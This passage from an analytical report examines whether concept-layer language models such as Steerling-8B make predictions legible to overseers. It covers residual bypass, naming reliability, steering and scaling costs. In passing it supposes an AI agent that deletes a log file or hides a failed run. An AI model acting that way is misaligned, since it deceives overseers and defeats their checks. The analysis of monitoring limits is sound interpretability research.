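F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 100. On emotions, F1 fell most for labels with fewer than 100 test examples, by about 12 points, compared with 3 for the most common labels. That pattern would be a problem for oversight, because the behaviour worth catching is often rare.

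Removing the ten concepts that most supported an emotion label lowered its probability by 28 percentage points on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.1. Ranjbar and colleagues say this shows that the predictions rely on the concepts, but not that the concepts mean anything. Their control supports this caution, because a version with one module at the final layer and no concept penalties had a larger drop, of 49 points.

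The concept names are less reliable. Automated auditors compared 300 of them with the supporting texts and accepted 65% under the strict criterion. One concept called "Politics" responded mostly to sport, including mentions of knee injuries and the Champions League. The adapters close the bypass that CB-LLM left open, but some of the unnamed content has moved into concepts with wrong or vague names.

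In their comparison on AG News, CB-LLM scored 0.82 for how closely its concepts keep to single topics, against 0.51 and 0.39 for two versions of the adapters. One would expect a high score if CB-LLM's correction step had tied each concept to one class, but generating the concepts class by class would also raise the score.

The verb task is the closest Ranjbar and colleagues come to text generation. The model fills one gap in a sentence, choosing from its whole vocabulary using only 768 concept values. For toxic comments, about 22 concepts were noticeably active at a time, and the top ten accounted for 96% of the total activation. For a missing verb, about 546 were active, and the top ten accounted for 17%. Passing one word through a concept layer with no bypass therefore reduced accuracy somewhat and produced an explanation with more than 500 entries. A reviewer would have several hundred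 such lists to read for a page of generated text. Ranjbar and colleagues do not claim that the method extends to open-ended generation.

### Retrofitting against building in

Retrofitting lets a developer keep a capable model and only fine-tune it. However, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) observes that bottlenecks fitted to frozen image networks usually need residual connections to match ordinary accuracy, and that concept training cannot shape the information that passes through these connections. *Concept Layers* (2025), which also proposes a retrofitting method, criticizes CB-LLM for placing its bottleneck at the last layer, being tied to particular tasks, and depending on an outside language model for its concepts.

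In their adapter experiments, Ranjbar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning RoBERTa on emotions first, freezing it, and only then training the concept modules. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, with an F1 of 50.9 against 45.9 for joint training. But the predictor then relied mainly on the last layers, where the network had already adapted to the task, so the concepts probably described a judgement the model had largely formed by other means. If so, retrofits will tend to lose the least accuracy when they change least about how a model works.

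A model trained with a concept layer from the start may learn to organise its computation around the concepts, but it doesn't have to. Steerling-8B was trained this way, yet its concept layer also sits after all the ordinary layers, just before the model scores words.

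## How Steerling-8B expresses its predictions in named concepts

An ordinary language model ends in a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what the network has computed at a given position, and an output layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Steerling-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and the concept layer rewrites it as a sum just before the output layer. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post Guide Labs published with the model's weights in February, divides the sum into three parts: about 33,000 known concepts, which were named and labeled before training; about 100,000 unknown concepts, which are slots the model fills by itself; and a residual, which holds whatever is left. The full equations, which the company published in August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, show that the sum restricts the model less than it first appears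 to.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and the researchers also trained conventional models with one. They chose diffusion partly because a model trained to fill in blanks learns to treat a blank as missing information, so gradually replacing a word in the prompt with a blank is a fair way to estimate how much that word mattered.

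### Atlas, a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts

The company built its concept vocabulary with a pipeline called Atlas. The researchers sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A Mistral language model tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases about its subject, purpose and tone, which gave about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. They dropped about 17,000 clusters that the Mistral model scored as incoherent, used the same model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts and used it to label the training text, about 11 billion chunks.

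Of the 33,732 labels, about 33,600 describe content, 80 describe tone and 38 mark references to demographic groups. The researchers class only eight as relevant to alignment. The concepts follow what the training documents discuss, so science accounts for 38% of the library, with more than 3,700 concepts in analysis, geometry and algebra alone. This is a sensible way to cover a corpus, but it may not provide names for what an overseer would want to catch, since few web pages are about an agent concealing a failed run.

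The labels are also fairly loose. The annotator's labels for text it had not seen scored 2.94 on average, where 2 means that a concept is weakly present in a chunk and 3 means that it is moderately present. The scores came from the same Mistral model that had tagged the text and named the clusters, so a mistake it makes consistently could go undetected at every stage. Human raters checked small samples from the earlier stages and scored them about 0.4 points higher than the model did.

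### Working out one output score

Let h be the hidden state. Each known concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a direction Kᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as h. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives the known part, k̂. The unknown concepts give û in the same way. The residual is what remains:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer has a list of weights W_y for each token y, and the token's score splits into three terms:

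score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first two terms split further, so that known concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y).

Suppose the hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, 1), and the weights for the word "deposit" were (3, −1). An ordinary model would give the word a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Suppose also that the concept layer detects "tenancy law" at 0.9, with direction (1, 0), and "formal tone" at 0.2, with direction (0, 1). One unknown concept is active at 0.5, with direction (1, 1). Weighted by these values, the three directions add up to (1.4, 0.7), which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0.3).

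| Part of the score for "deposit" | Tenancy law detected | Tenancy law missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (known) | +2.7 | 0 |
| Formal tone (known) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Unknown concept | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Residual | +1.5 | +4.2 |
| Score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Score if the residual were removed | 3.5 | 0.8 |

In the right-hand column, the layer does not detect that the text is about tenancy law, but the score is still 5.0 because the residual has grown by exactly what the concept would have contributed. The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so adding it to k̂ and û always gives h. With the residual intact, the output layer therefore receives the original hidden state, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states in an appendix.

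The split therefore accounts for each prediction exactly, but it does not by itself restrict what information the model can use. If someone replaced all 33,732 directions with random ones, the contributions would still add up exactly and the model would write the same text. The strict loan model was restricted because its f received only three concept values.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that passes only k̂ + û to the output layer. With that design, a missed concept would have lowered the score from 3.5 to 0.8, although much of the prediction could still have passed through unknown concepts. The researchers kept the residual in the released model because a version trained without it was clearly less capable.

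The accounting also affects corrections. If an editor sets "tenancy law" to zero and holds the residual at its old value, the score drops from 5.0 to 2.3, matching the 2.7 in the table. If the software recalculates the residual after the edit, the score stays at 5.0. Even when the residual is held fixed, anything it already contains about tenancy law stays in the score.

### What training adds to the accounting

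The most direct remedy is residual dropout. During training, the researchers randomly blanked parts of ε, at a rate of 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in the shorter second run, which they call mid-training. When part of the residual is missing, the model has to predict the hidden words from the concepts, so it does better if the concepts hold the information that matters. Missing a concept then makes its predictions worse, as in the last row of the table.

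Four losses, the scores that training tries to reduce, also shape the layer. The language modelling loss measures how well the model fills in the blanks. The concept loss compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. Since a label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, the researchers combine the activations kₜ at the chunk's blanked tokens into the probability that it occurs at least once:

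P = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − kₜ)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. But 150 tokens with an activation of only 0.02 each also give a high P, 0.95. Training can therefore score a concept as present in a passage even if it is barely active at any token, or is strongly active on the wrong word. The formula also counts every unlabelled concept as absent, even though the annotator limits how many labels it assigns to a chunk.

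The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever the correct known concepts don't account for, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the same information doesn't appear in both. It measures only linear correlation, which suits contributions that add up linearly but doesn't penalise other kinds of dependence. Neither loss checks whether a concept matches its name. If "tenancy law" also encoded the writer's nationality, only the concept loss would penalise this, and only to the extent that the extra information made the activations differ from the labels.

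Teacher forcing is meant to limit such leakage. For part of training, the researchers replaced the model's activations for known concepts with the labelled values before passing them to the output layer, much as Koh and colleagues did throughout independent training. They did this all the time at first, half the time by the end of the main run, and not at all by the end of mid-training, because a finished model has to work without labels.

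These measures do seem to have moved most of the prediction into concepts. The researchers compute the share as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

and average it over held-out text. It was 85% after the main run, 88% after mid-training and 89% after further training on instructions. In the invented example it is (2.5 + 1.0) / 5.0, or 70%, of which the named concepts supply 50 points and the unknown one 20. For Steerling-8B the published percentages combine known and unknown concepts, so they are an upper limit on the share that runs through concepts named in advance.

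Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also overstate how much the concepts contribute. If the known part contributed +5, the unknown part −5 and the residual +1, the concepts' share would be 91%, even though they cancelled out and the residual supplied the entire score. Guide Labs has better evidence that this isn't typical. When it removed the residual from the trained model, results on several benchmarks changed only slightly. The model can therefore answer benchmark questions using the concepts alone, but this is weak evidence about longer writing or the rare output for which the residual was decisive.

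### Five conditions for "inherent interpretability"

The researchers call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions.

1. Nativeness: the concepts take part in the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the listed contributions predict the effect of changing a concept, within a stated tolerance.
3. Validity: the changes used to test the explanation resemble states that the model met in training.
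4. Interpretation: each name and description is accurate about what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern what a person can learn from the explanation. Separating the two groups helps because leakage can occur without affecting the first three. In the researchers' example, the contribution listed for a variable called "sports" is still correct when the variable also encodes gender.

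Steerling-8B satisfies agreement exactly when the concept layer is edited and the residual is held fixed. Its nativeness is less certain, because the concept terms are added to the sum and then subtracted again within the residual. Whether they contribute to predictions therefore depends on what the model has learned from dropout and the losses. Coverage depends on a threshold that the developer chooses, and a model that hardly uses its concepts would pass if the threshold were low enough.

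All five conditions apply to particular questions about an output, and the researchers write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable." Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary layers before the concept layer, which holds only about 4% of the parameters. All the computation that produces the last hidden state, including any recall, comparison or planning, happens in those 32 layers. The researchers define a concept as a topic that people can understand, so for the agent that deleted the log file, the concept layer would show topics but not the reason for the deletion.

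Two other tools help answer the different question of where an output came from. The first estimates how strongly each prompt word affected the output but doesn't show what the 32 layers did with that word. The second uses a separate model's index of the training data to find similar passages, and the researchers say that it identifies resemblance rather than causes.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

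A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so the researchers had people check a sample. They drew 100 concepts from across the library and listed the words that are unusually common in text labeled with each one. If a word makes up 2% of the text with the label and 0.1% of all text, its "lift" is 20. Nine annotators, who saw only these words, named each concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a concept.

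The annotators gave 303 responses. They rated the concept as recognisable (4 or 5) in 55% of them and borderline in 27%, and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. The 55% is a better result than it looks, because the task was harder than approving a supplied name. Some of the concepts are also technical, and the annotators won't have been experts in all of them.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from.

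| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names scored higher than the human ones, and the wrong names scored well below both. So the pipeline is good at naming a list of words, at least for these 34 concepts, which make up about one in a thousand of the concepts in the library.

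The annotators judged only the dictionary and saw nothing from inside Steerling-8B, so their judgments don't show whether the model's variables follow the definitions. To test that, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's direction favours most and had the Mistral model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially represent the concept" and "mostly represent" it. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Both results are encouraging, but the Mistral model that gave the ratings also wrote the names, and neither result rules out leakage.

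### Steering, and concepts that did not respond

If a direction represents the concept it is named for, adding more of it should make the text express that concept more strongly. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. One neutral prompt, the start of a list of things to know before beginning, normally led to advice about installing software, but adding different concepts changed the subject. A language model judge rated how strongly each text expressed the chosen concept, and the average rating rose from 0.015 to 0.783. Text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

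The August paper repeated the exercise with 72 concepts and also tested the obvious alternative of putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The judge scored the concept and the quality each from 0 to 2. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
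| After the main run, concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did but reduced quality substantially, and prompting had the better combined score. Mid-training brought steering almost level with the earlier prompting result. A user who only wants text about tenancy law could reasonably ask for it in a prompt. Steering is more interesting as a test of the concept layer, where its failures are more informative than its average scores.

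After the main run, steering worked poorly for rarer concepts. Roughly a third never activated, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. This can happen because the network that detects a concept and the direction that represents it are separate sets of learned numbers, and only training makes them agree. The researchers steer by adding the direction to the hidden state in the ordinary layers, before the concept layer. If the detector then stays near zero, any effect has to reach the output through other concepts or the residual. Someone reading the list of concepts would see almost nothing under "tenancy law" even while the researchers were steering the model towards it.

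The researchers attribute the problem to the absence of such pushes in training, which is a failure of validity in their own terms. In mid-training they therefore labelled about 400 million tokens individually and added two losses. One rewards the detector for responding when they add the concept's direction, and the other rewards the model for choosing words typical of the concept. In a smaller trial of this method, the target concept activated after a single push. This training makes steering more dependable, but it also makes steering weaker evidence about ordinary predictions, because the model has now been trained to respond to it.

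Nguyen argues that the layer's linear design makes the effects of interventions predictable. This is true for edits at the concept layer, as the drop from 5.0 to 2.3 showed. But an intervention in the earlier layers passes through more of the network before it reaches the output, so the simple sum no longer predicts the result.

Removing a concept took more than deleting its term. The August method pushes the hidden state away from the concept and lowers the scores of only those words that the concept's direction favours. It is limited to those words because plain subtraction also raised the scores of unrelated words that happened to point the other way. Subtracting "academic and commercial publishing", for example, raised the score of "breakpoints". Each concept raises or lowers the score of nearly every word in the vocabulary, and some of these effects have little to do with the concept's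 name.

### Reading 160 concepts for every token

After mid-training the layer uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token. Anything that further concepts might have contributed goes into the residual. The complete explanation of a 1,000-token answer could therefore contain

1,000 × (32 + 128) = 160,000

concept contributions, plus 1,000 residuals. At one second each, the contributions would take more than 44 hours to read. Four-fifths of them could belong to unknown concepts, which have no name until somebody studies the trained model and gives them one.

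People seem able to use far fewer concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of image classifiers on human participants and put the practical limit at 32 concepts. Steerling-8B can use that many known concepts for a single token. The comparison is rough, since checking a photograph for objects is different from reading a list of topics beside a sentence, and practised reviewers might manage more. Little newer evidence is available to settle the question, and the Steerling annotators named concepts but did not use them to predict an output or find a mistake.

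A reviewer can read a summary instead of the full list, because the researchers add up each concept's contributions over a chunk of text and rank the totals. A 1,000-token answer in chunks of 150 tokens has about seven chunks, so reading the top ten concepts in each would mean reading 70 entries, which is manageable. But a concept that adds 2 to the score of one word and takes 2 from another has a total of zero, so the reviewer would miss it. The many concepts with small contributions can also outweigh the few with large ones. If Steerling-8B spreads its predictions across concepts as widely as Ranjbar and colleagues' adapters did when filling in a missing verb, 70 entries would leave out most of the contributions the layer recorded.

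## What legibility cost Steerling-8B

The researchers who built Steerling-8B argue that a concept layer slightly reduces a model's capability and that the loss does not grow with the model's size. In their summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they write that interpretable models track opaque ones "with the same slope and a small constant gap". If they are right, a developer could add such a layer to a far larger model without falling behind competitors. Their evidence comes from small models with and without the layer, and from Steerling-8B.

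### Four families of small models

The researchers trained four families of models: conventional left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. They trained each family at four compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. Within each budget they trained four to six sizes of model and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every run used about the same amount of compute. A model too small for its budget can't make full use of the text, and one too large is trained on too little. Loss plotted against model size therefore forms a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best loss the family can reach for that budget.

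Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The unit is the nat, and a drop of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10% more probability. The researchers fitted each family's four best losses to a power law,

L = a × C^α

where C is compute. With α at −0.060, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 13%. They also fitted a second formula to all the runs in a family,

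L = L∞ + A/P^a + B/D^b

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is a floor, the loss that would remain however large P and D became.

| Family | Compute budgets (FLOP) | Exponent α (90% interval) | Loss floor L∞ (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Conventional with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
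| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both pairs in the table, loss falls faster with compute when the model has a concept layer, and the intervals for the slopes do not overlap. Taken at face value, this means the gap between interpretable and opaque models shrinks as compute grows. For diffusion models, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the interpretable model's loss by about 8% relative to the opaque model's, and at some budget the interpretable model would have the lower loss. The loss floors imply the same, since the models with concepts have the lower floor in both pairs. But there is no obvious reason why a layer that adds training objectives would make a network better at predicting text in the long run.

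### The same library in every model

The researchers attribute the steeper slopes to the concept library. Even the smallest models with concepts carried Steerling-8B's full set of known and unknown concepts. The concept layer's parameters grow in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the ordinary network's grow with the square of the width times the number of layers, so the concept layer takes up a larger share of a smaller model.

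| Parameters in the ordinary network | Concept layer's share of all parameters |
|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% |

The layer accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic per token in the smallest model and about 3% in Steerling-8B, according to the researchers' formula for compute. The smallest interpretable models therefore do worse than they would with a sensibly sized library, which makes the improvement from small to large models look steeper. The researchers set higher budgets for the families with concepts for this reason, but they still expect the fitted exponents to be too steep.

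This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the case for a constant gap, because nobody knows how much of the steepness comes from the library. Without the library's contribution, the slopes might be equal, or the interpretable models might improve more slowly than the opaque ones, which would be the growing penalty that the researchers want to rule out. A sweep in which the library grew with the model could distinguish between these possibilities.

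The comparison is most direct at compute budgets of 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰ FLOP, which both kinds of model share or nearly share. The researchers plot a small gap there, although their tables list exponents and floors rather than the size of the gap in nats. The opaque families span a factor of 17 in compute, and the interpretable ones a factor of 31. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude, but that is true only if they include Steerling-8B, which has no opaque counterpart.

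The researchers expect the layer's share of parameters to fall below 1% in frontier models. That assumes the concept library stays the same size, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of numbers as long as the hidden state, so 3.4 million of them at Steerling-8B's width would need about 28 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the whole model has. The researchers compressed the unknown concepts to about a fifteenth of their original size, and might do the same for known ones. But a larger system will probably need more known concepts, and the researchers' estimate leaves out the parameters those would add.

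Labelling the concepts also took compute. The annotator, which has about 0.6 billion parameters, processed roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, it used about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a little over 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. This excludes the compute used to build the library, but labelling clearly would add little to the compute the design needs.

### The predicted and actual loss at 8 billion parameters

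Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 250 times the largest compute budget in the sweeps. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and the model did worse, reaching 2.72. That error of 0.11 nats is respectable for such a long extrapolation. The plain power law predicted 2.25, so it missed by more than four times as much. On the fitted slope of −0.072, reaching a loss of 2.61 would take about 1.8 times the compute, and more if the curve is flattening.

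Some of the error may come from differences in training. The small models were trained only on filtered web text, with the proportion of blanked tokens drawn evenly from a wide range. Steerling-8B was also trained on code, mathematics and synthetic questions, and far more of its text was blanked late in the main run.

A good forecast helps a developer plan an interpretable model, but it does not show how much interpretability raised the model's loss. Measuring that would require an opaque model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute, and the researchers did not train one at 8 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the small opaque models is no substitute, because the estimated floor, the loss an infinitely large opaque diffusion model would approach, is too uncertain. The central estimate is 2.66 nats, only 0.06 below Steerling-8B's loss, but the bottom of the interval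 is 1.95, which is 0.77 below it. The floor also depends on how the researchers estimate a diffusion model's loss. Four methods applied to the same opaque models gave floors from 1.91 to 3.35.

### Training without the residual

Every model with concepts in the sweeps kept the residual, which passes on to the output layer whatever the concepts miss. Such a design should carry a small penalty. It adds some extra parameters, some competing training goals, and random blanking of the residual, but the model does not have to make its predictions through the concepts alone.

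The researchers tested a stricter design without a residual once, by comparing two models of about 1.5 billion parameters that differed only in whether they had one. The model without a residual did worse from the start and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four endings best continues a passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the improvement over chance. The stricter model's concept contribution, the share of each prediction that runs through concepts, was necessarily 100%, because it had no other route. The researchers kept the residual partly because they did not know how this performance gap would compound at larger scale.

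For an overseer who wants a guarantee that nothing bypasses the concepts, the performance loss that matters is the one from removing the residual, which has been measured at only one model size. The small, constant gap applies to a design that keeps the residual. Even the model without a residual could use unknown concepts, so a model restricted to named concepts would presumably lose more.

The test may still exaggerate the problem. In the default settings, no learning signal from the word predictions passes back through the unknown concepts, so training without the residual may also have removed a path through which the rest of the network learns. That could explain why a small model that never had a residual did badly, while removing it from the finished Steerling-8B barely changed several benchmark results. If so, a developer could train with a residual and delete it before release. They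 would need to test the resulting model on more than benchmarks, since the residual might matter most in unusual cases.

### How much of the 87.6% has a name

After mid-training, Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 0.876. That figure includes the unknown concepts, which nobody has named. They could account for almost all of it, because the researchers' tables do not list known and unknown concepts separately.

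One of the researchers' smaller experiments suggests that the unknown concepts matter a great deal. Compressing the numbers that represent them lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to about 0.80, even though the researchers left the known concepts unchanged. The model's predictions depended more on the residual because the unknown concepts had less capacity.

Morishige (2026), an outside user, reports a more direct figure in *Can You See What's Inside?* He ran the weights released in February on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that known concepts accounted for 7% to 18% of the concept contribution at each token. If that split were typical, known concepts would supply about 6% to 16% of the prediction, since 0.18 × 0.876 is about 0.16. One short sentence is very little evidence, and his calculation may not match the researchers' metric exactly.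 The known concepts also fit some words better than others. For "popular", the top known concept was about popularity and fame, but for "Python" it was about data types in code.

The researchers could settle the question by leaving the unknown term out of the top of their formula:

named share = |k̂ · W_y| / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The named share is probably well below 0.876, but we can't be more precise until someone publishes the figure for a broad sample of text.

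Researchers can name some unknown concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including concepts for British spelling, typing errors and garbled Unicode characters. Naming them is post-hoc interpretability, but an unknown concept is easier to study than an arbitrary direction in an ordinary model because its contribution to each word is already available.

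### Whether the concept layer improves with scale

The researchers also claim that larger models are easier to understand. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model: how accurately the layer detects known concepts, how well it separates known from unknown ones, how much of the prediction runs through concepts, and how well the words each concept makes more likely match its name. Increasing model size mainly improved detection and separation, while more training text did more for the match between words and names, so no single way of dividing a compute budget is best for all four.

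The researchers first fitted these measures to total compute alone, which explained 49% to 75% of the variation among models. They then fitted them to parameters and tokens separately, which explained 62% to 94%. The two approaches gave different forecasts for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
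| Match between words and names (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B separated known and unknown concepts better than predicted, which is true of the forecast based on compute. But the overlap between the two was about two and a half times the level forecast from parameters and tokens, which explained more of the variation. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

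The fits also differ in their long-run predictions. For diffusion models, the fit to compute has concept contribution rising towards 100%. The fit to parameters and tokens, which matches the small models better, levels off at about 86% (interval 85% to 88%), which would leave about 14% of the prediction in the residual however large the model became. In both fits, the measures improve over the sizes tested, which is encouraging. But the measures test the concept layer and not the network that feeds it, so they do not show that a larger model as a whole is easier to understand.

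### Benchmarks against other models

The researchers compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven tests. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects with four options per question, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
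| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or 11%, below the other six models' average of 57.8. That is a respectable result for the model with the least compute in the table. Its MMLU score is less impressive. Random guessing would score 25, and Steerling-8B beat that by only about half as much as LLaMA 3 8B did.

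Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that test, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K before mid-training, when the researchers added a collection of mathematical text that raised the score to 44.4.

LLaDA 8B is the opaque model in the table most similar to Steerling-8B, because it is also a diffusion model of this size and used only about twice the compute. It scores 10 points higher on average, with most of that lead coming from MMLU and mathematics, which depend heavily on training data. The two models tie on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on tests of physical common sense and science questions. The gap is wider between the versions trained to follow instructions, which score 33.6 for Steerling-8B and 54.7 for LLaDA on a different set of six tests. These comparisons don't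 isolate how much the concept layer lowered scores, but they don't suggest that the drop was negligible either.

Mistakes unrelated to the concept layer also lowered Steerling-8B's scores. During the main run, the researchers gradually raised the proportion of blanked text from about 20% to about 80%. The model's MMLU score peaked near the midpoint of training, then fell by about a quarter to 29.8, not far above chance. Too much blanking was clearly a large part of the problem. When the researchers continued training on 10 billion more tokens in two ways, the score recovered to 41.6 with blanking spread evenly across all levels and fell to 28.0 with heavy blanking.

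The training data had too little mathematics and code, slightly over 100 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens. Even after mid-training, the model solved only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval and 11.0% in MBPP, two programming tests that the comparison with the six other models omits. These low scores matter to anyone hoping to use the design in coding agents, but they are probably due more to the training data than to the concept layer.

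These faults make the benchmarks a poor measure of how much the concept layer hurts performance, and they probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers chose diffusion partly to measure the influence of each prompt word, so the trouble with blanking is an indirect result of making this model legible. A developer who wanted only the concept layer could add it to a conventional model and avoid that trouble.

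### Outside checks

Morishige found no independent benchmarks of Steerling-8B as of March 2026, and no outside group appears to have repeated the scaling sweeps since then. The main run took about 161,000 hours on A100 processors, so at the same efficiency the most compute-intensive run in the sweeps would take roughly 700 hours. A university laboratory could do several runs of that size and repeat the comparison with smaller libraries for the smaller models.

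Outsiders have looked more at whether the concepts are useful. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried to correct models' mistakes by changing their internal states, which in Steerling-8B meant setting known concepts to chosen values. It concludes that such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". However, it describes Steerling-8B's concept library as medical, when the concepts come from general web text, code and academic writing, so the result may not reflect the model used as its designers intended. A forum post about Guide Labs' release raised the more basic concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The scaling results don't rule this out, because a model that carried its predictions in the residual could also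 reach a low loss.

### The distance to frontier compute

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute for a frontier model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 6,600 times the compute used to train Steerling-8B, and newer models may have used more. Steerling-8B has no opaque counterpart to compare it with, so any estimate of the penalty for legibility at frontier scale has to extrapolate from the largest opaque models in the sweeps. Grok 4 used about five million times as much compute as those models. The researchers based their conclusion on compute budgets that differ by a factor of 17 in one family and 31 in the other.

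Over such a distance, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. For diffusion models with concepts, extending the plain power law to Grok 4's compute gives a loss of about 1.2, while the formula with a floor cannot go below 1.94 on its central estimate. The two forecasts are at least 0.7 nats apart, so they cannot show whether an interpretable model would be 0.05 or 0.2 nats behind an opaque one.

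Steerling-8B's training shows that results from small models may not hold in larger ones. In models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the blanking schedule that later lowered MMLU scores looked slightly better than the alternative, and the late increase in overlap between known and unknown concepts did not appear. Both problems emerged with five times as many parameters and far more text. Frontier developers also put their models through long reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, whereas Steerling-8B's training stopped at imitating example answers.

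The fits justify a larger experiment. Ten times Steerling-8B's compute would be enough for a useful one if the developer also trained an opaque model on the same data, used a concept library suited to the model's size, and included a version without the residual, which lets information bypass the concept layer. The results so far make it reasonable to expect that a model with the residual would perform only slightly worse than an opaque one at that scale. They give no basis for estimating how much worse a model without the residual would perform, and they don't support reliable estimates for either design at frontier scale.

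## Written reasoning in frontier models as a natural-language bottleneck

Frontier reasoning models already have a readable layer between the input and the answer, because they write out their reasoning before they reply or act. Developers train them to do this because it makes them more capable, whereas the overhead of Steerling-8B's concept layer needs a separate justification. The reasoning is also written in sentences, so a reviewer could learn from it why an agent deleted a log file, not just which topics were active at the time.

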